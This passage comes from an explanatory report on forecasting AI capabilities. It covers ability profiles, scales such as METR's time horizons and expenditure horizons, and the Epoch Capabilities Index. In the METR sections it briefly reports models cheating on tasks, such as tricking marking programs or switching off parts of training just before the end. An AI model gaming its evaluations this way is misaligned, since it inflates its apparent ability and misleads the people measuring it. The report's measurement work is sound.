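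- τ (tau) controls how much the weakest ability dominates. Near 0, the formula takes a plain average of the margins. At very high values, only the smallest margin counts. Prunty and colleagues set it to 1.

Suppose a question requires three abilities and a system has margins of 3, 3 and −2, with α at 0. The plain average gives a 79% chance of success, but soft-min gives 29%. Raising the two strong margins from 3 to 10 leaves the soft-min chance at about 29%, while raising only the weak margin from −2 to 0 lifts it to 73%.

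The researchers know which questions each system got right but not its ability levels, so they use the formula with Bayes' rule to infer the levels from the answers. They start with a broad range of plausible levels for each ability, then give more weight to those that would make the system's right and wrong answers likely. This produces a range for each ability, which is wider when the answers provide little evidence about it.

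To check the procedure, they simulated 20 systems with known profiles and tried to recover those profiles. The correlation between the true and recovered strengths and weaknesses was 0.92. However, the simulated systems answered questions using the same soft-min formula, so the result shows only that the method works if its assumptions are right. The researchers chose τ partly because it worked well in the simulation, and they leave open whether real tasks behave the same way.

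Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to pick the five abilities that mattered most for each of their main activities and to divide 100 points among those five. They then scored how well each AI system suited each activity using a weighted geometric mean, in which a strong ability can partly make up for a weak one. They did not use soft-min, in which the weakest ability dominates, to match systems to work. They also didn't test how well the method predicted success at work.

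The employees also rated importance, which differs from difficulty. Reading may be essential to a clerk's job even if all the documents are simple. The researchers therefore describe the scores as comparisons between systems, not probabilities of success. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 work activities, largely because employees gave weight to much the same abilities for every activity.

The method also has a drawback for tracking progress, because all the systems share the constant α, which the researchers estimate from the whole group. Adding or removing a system can therefore shift every system's overall level. A forecaster would have to refit old and new systems together at every update, whereas the ADeLe levels can stay as they are.

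### Domains defined by risk

The risk areas in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework make it easy to see what a high level would mean, but each area is broad. In the break-in example, finding flaws and moving through a network unnoticed are both part of cybersecurity, so a single cybersecurity level would not show whether a system is better at one than the other. Sorting by area of harm also gives little information about why a system failed, which makes it harder to judge a harm that nobody has listed yet.

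A forecaster can combine the two approaches by using the harm to decide which tasks matter, then rating those tasks with the scales researchers apply to benchmark questions. Prunty and colleagues say rating tasks this way would put jobs and AI systems on a single scale, but consider it impractical for a whole organisation because so many activities would need rating. A forecaster studying three or four routes to one harm might need to rate only a few dozen steps.

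### How uneven current systems are

Evidence of jaggedness goes out of date quickly, so each gap needs checking against newer models. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback. The games in ARC-AGI-3 require a similar ability, and GPT-6 Astra's results on them suggest this gap has narrowed a great deal, although the tests differ.

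The gap in long-term memory looks more persistent, judging by how little models learned in Epoch AI's repeated board games. Software that stores and summarizes past work may help a system work around this gap without improving the model's own memory.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, not including Astra. The estimates for three of them, on a scale where one unit equals one level of demand, were:

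| Dimension | Gemini 3.1 Pro | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 6.25 | 6.34 | 2.95 |
| Language | 5.03 | 2.90 | 4.07 |
| Information integration and control | 4.90 | 2.92 | 2.91 |
| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.42 | 4.32 |
| Action planning and simulation | 4.25 | 1.63 | 2.31 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 2.67 | 3.23 | 3.06 |
| Instrumental reasoning (how actions and objects bring about results) | 1.44 | 1.71 | −0.51 |
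| Object permanence (things still exist when out of sight) | 0.27 | −0.10 | 1.58 |
| *Questions answered correctly* | *73.3%* | *61.8%* | *44.8%* |

Planning was a general weakness, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has largely overcome it, scoring 4.25 while the next best of the six systems scored 2.37. Even the strongest systems still scored low on instrumental reasoning and object permanence.

The last two findings need some caution. A level-4 demand for one ability isn't necessarily as hard as a level-4 demand for another, so comparisons down a column depend partly on how strictly the researchers wrote each scale. Comparisons along a row are safer, but the object permanence row looks odd because Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest score of the six systems despite having answered the fewest questions correctly overall. It may be better at object permanence, but this is also the ability that the method separated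 least well from the others. A forecaster should look for a direct test before relying on that score.

Ability can also vary within a single field. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models whether each advance would happen, which mechanism would make it possible, how the models themselves would achieve it, and when it would appear. The main results cover advances that came after each model's training data ended.

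GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, chose the right mechanism from four options 79.2% of the time. It was right about whether an advance would happen at all 49.1% of the time, which is about chance. The best of the six models scored 52.6% on those questions, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4 also predicted that advances would arrive 9.5 months later than they did, on average. Letting models search the web for material from before their cutoff improved the results but didn't remove the problem.

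The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about in training. It would probably have done better on those if the test mainly measured foresight. The questions mix real findings with slightly altered versions, which may be part of the difficulty. In one example, GPT-5.4 rejected a true claim about a way to make opioids more effective in mice, then accepted a version that changed the effect. The test may therefore measure attention to fine detail as much as forecasting.

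The open-ended answers give better evidence of a gap. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for how specific a proposed solution was rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, while the score for how closely it matched what scientists later did rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Tracking "science" as one domain would average an ability that improved quickly with one that improved slowly. The newest model Wu and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, so later models may have narrowed the gap.

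### Where to cut, when to merge

A domain should be narrow enough that a system strong in one part of it won't fail at another part that the harm requires. In the break-in example, that means tracking flaw-finding and stealth separately. Domains should also separate abilities that improve for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while logical reasoning and understanding other minds benefit when the model reasons at length before answering. If developers stop making models larger but keep extending their reasoning, these abilities will improve at different rates.

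The amount of data limits how finely ability can be divided. With 400 questions in one domain and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. Dividing the same questions among 20 domains leaves 20 in each and raises the margin to 22 points, enough to hide a year's progress. At the other extreme, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues to two, neither of which covers vision or hearing.

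If raters can't agree on how much of an ability a question requires, the forecaster should rewrite the scale or drop the domain, as Prunty and colleagues did with attention. Two abilities that always appear together in the questions are harder to handle. Merging them makes the estimates more stable, but doesn't mean they are the same ability. One of the eight dimensions in the workplace study combines planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial navigation, though a system could easily be good at planning a fraud and bad at finding its way around a building.

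Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for a question that demands a lot of one ability and none of the other. They note that such questions can exist even when two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.8. If the forecaster can write some, it is better to add them to the test and keep the abilities separate. If nobody can, merging the abilities loses very little. Even then, the forecaster should keep the results for each question so that they can redraw the domains later and recalculate the old scores. Otherwise, a change of categories could look like a jump in ability.

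Some domains have no good test. Most of the benchmarks in the ADeLe battery require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, and a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Leaving such a domain out is the worst response, because using a total or an average then amounts to assuming that the system's ability in that domain is typical.

It is better to keep an untested domain in the profile with a wide range. The method used by Prunty and colleagues does this automatically. It starts by putting 95% of the probability for each ability between about 1.4 and 4.6, and an ability that no question tests would keep that range. The midpoint of 3 would then be an assumption, so a chart shouldn't show it as a measurement. Experts may be able to narrow the range. If a serious harm depends on the untested ability, though, a forecaster will probably learn more from even 20 new tasks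 for it than from another thousand questions in a domain that already has plenty.

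## Choosing a scale: percentages, human ranks, task length and cost

Each domain in a capability profile needs a scale. Almost any scale can show which of two systems is better, but forecasters usually also want to say that progress has sped up or that a system is halfway to a threshold. Such statements only make sense if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of something, as degrees Celsius do. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay by Gregory Lewis, argues that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. A small rise in a score could reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. Forecasters still have to choose a scale, so they need to know what one unit of each scale means and where its steps stop being equal.

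### Percent correct

On a test of 300 questions, one percentage point is three more correct answers. The difference in ability this represents depends on which questions the test-makers happened to write. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most benchmarks are mixtures of tasks whose scores stretch some parts of the ability range and compress others.

Suppose a model improves at a perfectly steady pace and masters one more level of difficulty each year. The test has 100 questions, but its makers wrote most of them at the middle level:

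| Year | Questions at the newly mastered level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 3 | 60 | 80% |
| 4 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% |

Anyone plotting these scores would see a breakthrough in year 3 and a slowdown afterwards, and neither happened.

The post's real example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 very hard mathematics problems sorted into tiers of difficulty. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 newly solved problems. Better training might have improved the model's mathematics in general, or the model might have learned a single skill that 60 similar problems required. The score is the same either way, so someone has to check which problems the model solved to tell the difference. Even the ranking of two models can be unclear. In early 2026 one Google model appeared to solve about 40% of the problems in the lower tiers and 20% in the hardest, while another solved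 60% and 5%.

The post concludes that nobody should extrapolate from such scores or say we are some fraction of the way to AGI. One commenter objects that people often use percentages to judge each other, and that exam marks are at least passable at sorting people into jobs. Exam marks work for this because people who do well on an exam also tend to do well at the related work, which may not be true of AI systems.

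Percentages have a natural unit when the questions are a fair sample of the job. If a company draws 1,000 invoices at random from last year's and a system processes 95% of them correctly, someone will have to fix about one invoice in twenty. Plotting the failure rate is often better in this case, because going from 98% to 99% correct halves the number of corrections, while going from 50% to 51% reduces them by only 2%. When the questions are a mix that doesn't represent a particular job, it is safer to use the results to rank models roughly and to record the date when a model first solves a particular kind of problem.

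### Human ranks

A rank measures a system by how many people it outperforms. Suppose a system does as well in a contest as the top person in 600. People sometimes convert such a rarity into something like an IQ, which takes three steps:

1. Divide 1 by 600. About 0.17% of people perform at this level or above.
2. Assume that ability follows a bell curve, and find the point with 0.17% of the curve above it. This is 2.94 standard deviations above the average.
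3. Put the average at 100 and count 15 points for each standard deviation, as IQ tests do. The result is 100 + 15 × 2.94 = 144.

The same calculation for other rarities gives:

| Rarity | Standard deviations above average | IQ-like figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 60 | 2.13 | 132 |
| 1 in 600 | 2.94 | 144 |
| 1 in 6,000 | 3.59 | 154 |
| 1 in 60,000 | 4.15 | 162 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 6.33 | 195 |

One IQ point is a fifteenth of a standard deviation in the human population. The points are equal steps only because scores are assumed to follow a bell curve. They measure how rare a performance is among people, so they are a poor measure of how much more a system can do. A tenfold increase in rarity adds 12 points at first, then 10, then 8.

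A scale based on human rank can't measure ability beyond the best human. With about 8 billion people alive, the highest IQ would be about 195. An IQ of 250 would correspond to one person in roughly 10²³, so there is nobody at that level to compare a machine with. A system that narrowly beats the world champion has the same rank as one that always wins by a huge margin. The curve therefore goes flat once systems pass the best human, which is where a risk forecaster most needs to measure further progress.

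Chess players avoid this with Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, whether the players are beginners or programs that no human can beat, so equal steps are equal in this limited sense. But an Elo rating needs opponents and a clear winner, which most work doesn't have.

Ranks have a similar problem outside competitions because they require many people to be scored on the same task under the same conditions. Mathematics olympiads and programming contests provide this, but nobody ranks people on how well they move through a company's network undetected or run a laboratory.

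Contest entrants are also not a random sample of the population. If they are exactly the best 1% of the population at the skill, a performance that is 1 in 600 among them is 1 in 60,000 in the population. The same system therefore scores 144 or 162, depending on whether the forecaster compares it with the entrants or with everyone. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that "better than X% of people at a task we care about" is nevertheless the best available measure. It works well for forecasting when a system will outperform most professionals, as long as the forecast specifies which professionals.

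### Task length

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR uses this scale because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. Tasks that take a skilled person longer probably have more steps.

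The unit also lets very different tests share one scale. No single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks and measured them all in human working time.

The method has four steps, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe for the version of January 2026:

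1. METR collects tasks. There are 228, nearly all related to software, and they range from looking up a fact to jobs of about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.
2. Skilled people do the tasks while METR times them, usually in about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. Times of 1, 2 and 8 hours have an ordinary average of 3.7 hours but a geometric mean of 2.5. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure.
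3. The AI attempts each task several times without human help. METR doesn't count how long the AI takes.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is a logistic function, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- p is the AI's chance of completing a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
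- h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time.
- β (beta) controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The gap between them gives β. Success at 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Sixteen hours is 5.16 times as long as 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 2.37 doublings. So β = 1.386 ÷ 2.37, or about 0.59, and the formula then predicts the system's success at any length:

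| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 32% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 13% |

The decline is gradual. This system would finish almost a third of week-long tasks, yet it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes.

Retrying a failed task may also help less than these percentages imply. Based on METR's curves, if repeated runs were independent, all of an AI's runs on a given task would have the same result in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian find 83%. So a 50% success rate at a given task length comes partly from mixing tasks the AI nearly always completes with tasks it nearly always fails, rather than from an even chance on each.

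### Equal steps in task length

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's 50% horizons: about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. He notes that one could call GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2's. An hour of human work is a clearer unit than a percentage point, but it measures difficulty for an AI only if tasks that take more human effort are also harder for the AI.

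METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs, replacing the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

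Nguyen and Fithian tested the idea by fitting their curves to about four-fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicting results on the rest, repeating this five times. Both of their versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because they gave better estimates for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The strongest models passed that range some time ago, so the correction mainly changes the earlier part of the chart. However, they warn that there is no reason to expect the relationship to stay straight for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

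They also gave each AI an ability score that wasn't expressed in human time, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The spacing of the models on METR's chart may therefore be a decent measure of progress even where the labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

Some critics reject human time as a measure of difficulty. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the premise of the graph flawed. For software, the evidence is mostly against him, since Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts AI success well across METR's suite as a whole. His objection is stronger in other domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time had little to do with AI success on questions about videos, and later work that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant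 tasks. A forecaster who wants a time horizon for, say, laboratory biology should first check that AI systems fail more often on the tasks that take biologists longer, because otherwise a horizon in hours would mean very little.

### The top of the scale

METR's scale has no fixed maximum like 100%, but it becomes imprecise once a model can do most of the longest tasks. According to Lee, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. In May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR treated any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

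With β at 0.59, the formula gives a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours a 56% chance of completing a task that takes a person 30 hours, and a model with a horizon of 80 hours a 70% chance. If the suite has five such tasks, the first model would complete 2.8 of them on average and the second 3.5. Five tasks are therefore too few to tell the models apart, even though one horizon is twice the other.

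Longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour. Experienced programmers might also have to leave their jobs to take part. So METR has often estimated the times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the January suite, has measured human times for only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks.

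The results also depend on the task suite. In early January 2026, AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. Later that month, METR re-estimated 14 models on a new suite, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. The discrepancy is small, as the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but a forecast about time horizons should still name the suite it refers to.

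METR revised the chart again on 20 November 2026. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

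That figure is third-hand, and a forecaster would need its success rate and confidence interval before using it. If success falls with task length as in the table above, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 7 hours 45 minutes, while an 80% horizon of 40 hours would mean a 50% horizon of more than 200 hours.

Testers must also decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats, for example by tricking the marking program. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 8-hour tasks, of which 10 succeed honestly, 4 succeed by cheating and 6 fail. The success rate is 50% if the testers count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 62.5% if they exclude those attempts. If β is 0.59 and the same pattern holds at other task lengths, the 50% horizon would be 8, 22 or 15 hours respectively. None of these is obviously right. The first is useful to a customer who wants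 to know how much honest work to expect, while the other two are attempts to allow for what the model might have done if it hadn't cheated. Testers should state which rule they used when they publish a horizon.

### Unrealistic tasks and too few testers

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the most detailed case against the method. He thinks the method provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, and he has two main complaints.

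The first is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR's original paper acknowledged this and listed five differences from real work:

- A program marks every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or judgment.
- The AI doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings rarely change unless the AI changes them.

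METR also scored its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. On the messier half, none of the models in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, since the messier tasks come closest to what software engineers do.

The objection to the level of the time horizons has merit. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an engineer for two days, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports much shorter horizons from the AI companies' own work. But the 30% figure comes from models more than a year old, so it can't show how today's systems handle messy tasks. The more open-ended tasks in METR's November update partly answer the complaint.

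Witkin's second complaint is about the people whose work was timed. The 97 tasks in the middle of the original suite had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. METR found the testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin argues that paying them $50 to $100 an hour gave them a reason to work slowly.

The argument about pay seems weaker than the one about numbers, because METR also paid bonuses. Witkin himself reports that a tester who succeeded received half the hourly rate times the average time that everyone spent on the task, and that the fastest tester received a further bonus of the full hourly rate times that average. For someone on $80 an hour doing a task that took five hours on average, the two bonuses would be $200 and $400. Dawdling for an extra hour would earn $80 but put the $400 at risk. Testers therefore had good reason to hurry unless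 they knew they had no realistic chance of being fastest.

Three people per task is a small sample, and how much that matters depends on how a forecaster uses the result. If METR's testers were all twice as fast as typical engineers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would be unchanged.

METR doesn't appear to have answered Witkin directly, but an outsider has tested this part of his criticism. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results, treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. Random uncertainty in the times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 12 hours could be anything from about 5 to 28.

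METR averages only the successful human attempts, which has the opposite effect from the one Witkin worries about. People who gave up or ran out of time would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are and models look worse. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

The rate of growth changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make only the long tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

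Witkin also worries that models may have seen the answers. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families in the middle of the suite, and METR's documentation lists 11 of these as having public solutions. In another 10, the tasks themselves are public. Having seen the answers would raise a model's score without any gain in ability, and would do so unevenly. Adding new, unpublished tasks helps, and so does reporting scores on public and private tasks separately. If a model does much better on the public tasks, forecasters have reason to suspect that its score is inflated.

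### Cost

METR's time horizon also leaves out the cost of the AI's work. METR has proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, for problems where spending more keeps improving the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* defines it as the budget at which an AI and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more than the experts on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

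This works because AI agents tend to make quick, cheap gains and then run out of ideas, while people keep making progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people get a 1% improvement for every $2,500, however much they spend:

| Budget | Improvement by people | Improvement by AI |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| $2,500 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| $3,250 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $5,000 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

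The AI's expenditure horizon is $3,250. Unlike a pass/fail score, this measure counts partial progress. It also expresses staff time, the cost of running the AI and the computing power for experiments in dollars.

METR estimated the human work behind progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% increase in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour.

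Several OpenAI and Anthropic models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of total human work on the project. Some models also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

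The results fit together reasonably well. At $2,500 per 1%, people would need about $3,750 to match a gain of 1.5%, so a model that never gets past 1.5% can't have a horizon above about $3,750. But this limit depends heavily on the assumed wage. At $75 an hour, people would pay about $1,250 per 1%, and the same AI result would give a horizon of at most about $1,900. METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain. The contributors it interviewed said that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work, and people find it hard to remember and add up that kind of effort.

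Dollars are a natural unit for a company deciding whom to pay, but equal steps in dollars aren't equal steps in capability. A second 1% improvement may be much harder to find than the first, especially in a project that volunteers have already optimized for two years. The horizon can also rise because a model becomes cheaper to run, even if it is no more capable. To separate gains in capability from falling prices, a forecaster should record the size of the improvement, what the run cost and the prices that day, then recalculate old results at current prices.

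The NanoGPT result also doesn't show what current frontier models can do, because METR didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or anything later. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. A model that explores unfamiliar problems that much better might find improvements that the older ones missed.

The AIs in the test also worked alone, while researchers normally use AI as a tool. Someone who knows when to hand a problem to AI and when to take it back should in theory get more for each dollar than either people or AI alone. METR doesn't assume this, because in some of its earlier work people with AI did worse than people without it. Settling the question would require an experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI, which METR says would be very informative but hard to organize.

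## Combining many tests into one index

Profiles are hard to follow over many years because each domain may have its own scale, and its tests become too easy to distinguish the best models, usually within one to three years according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. A capability index addresses both problems by estimating one score per model from its results on many benchmarks. The main public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describe the statistical model behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded.

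### The case for one number

An index can cover a much wider range of ability than any single test. GPT-2 was clearly better than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a commonsense test about what a word in a sentence refers to. An index that combines easy and hard tests can place all four models on one scale. It can also compare models that never took the same test, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists among the index's main attractions.

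An index is also cheap to build because it reuses existing test results. METR has to pay people to do long tasks, and leaderboards based on Elo ratings need thousands of votes. A computer can fit the index's whole model in a few seconds.

Ho and colleagues don't give their statistical model any information about release dates or computing power, yet the scores of the best AI models rise over time in a nearly straight line, which would be unlikely if the scores were mostly noise. A developer who publishes only flattering results also has less influence on an index than on a single chart, because Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which publish unfavorable results too.

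### Item response theory

Suppose one pupil gets 80% in an easy exam and another gets 60% in a hard one. The marks alone don't show who is better. Psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. The theory gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* presents the theory's history in psychology as a model for AI testing.

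Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for task length. It keeps every expected score between 0% and 100%.

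With α at 1, two models that are one unit apart would get these scores:

| | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with C = 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Model with C = 3 | 95% | 50% |

The same gain in capability adds 7 percentage points on the easy test and 23 on the hard one. A test separates models best when their capability is close to its difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, describes the resulting tradeoff in writing a 1,000-question test. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is very sensitive within a narrow range. If they vary a lot, it covers a wide range but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

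The first kind of test has a steep slope. If α were 3, the score on the hard test in the table would rise from 5% to 50% over the same unit of capability, and to 95% over the next unit.

### Linking old and new models

The benchmarks can share a scale because some models have taken several of them. Here is the simplest case, with every slope at 1:

1. An old model scores 73% on an easy test of difficulty 0, so its capability is 1.
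2. A second model scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It also scores 27% on a hard test, so the difficulty of that test is 3.
3. A new model has only taken the hard test. It scores 73%, so its capability is 4.

The new model is therefore three units above the old one, although they have no test in common. But the comparison depends entirely on the second model. If its developer had trained it on questions similar to those in the hard test and it had scored 50% on that test, the test's estimated difficulty would drop to 2. The new model's estimated capability would then fall by one unit to 3, even though its own result hadn't changed.

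For this reason an index needs many links between tests. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. The scores cover about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. They then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. The ECI itself had grown to 41 benchmarks by June 2026.

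Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest tests because hardly any model does well on them yet. With a slope of 1, changing a score from 1% to 2% shifts the estimated difficulty by 0.7 units, while changing it from 50% to 51% shifts it by only 0.04. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest tests are somewhat too high.

Because the ECI fits all the results together, new results can also change old scores. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly even when nobody has retested it. Forecasters should therefore state which day's version of the ECI they mean, or whether revised values will count.

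### What a point is worth

The data can't determine the scale's unit or zero point. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all the expected scores the same, and so would adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. In *Scale constraints*, Briggs compares the choice of unit to choosing between inches and centimetres. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI then rescales the results for the ECI so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

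A forecaster can interpret an ECI value by looking up what models with similar values scored on real tests. The value means nothing by itself, and an ECI of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capable than 130. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and solved 8% of the FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini has 142.0 and solved 19%. A gap of about three points went with more than double the score on that test, but it would barely show on an exam that both models had already mastered.

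Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but this holds only within the chosen statistical model. Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that the intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ, and he is right mathematically. For example, three AI models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 seem to show steady progress. If we square the capabilities to get 1, 4 and 9, and change the formula to take the square root first, every expected score stays the same, but progress now seems to be speeding up. Benchmark results cannot show which version is right, so forecasters need to compare the index with something outside it.

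### From index points to hours

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both and kept the rest to check it. The result was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on the paper's scale, which gives a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives about 3 hours. Both horizons are close to METR's figures.

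Ho and colleagues measure the fit with R², which is 1 when predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average. The index scored 0.85, while the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare was 0.62. FrontierMath scored 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, scored below zero, even though METR's tasks are nearly all about software. This comparison is probably the best evidence for the index, because METR's suite isn't one of the 38 benchmarks that went into it.

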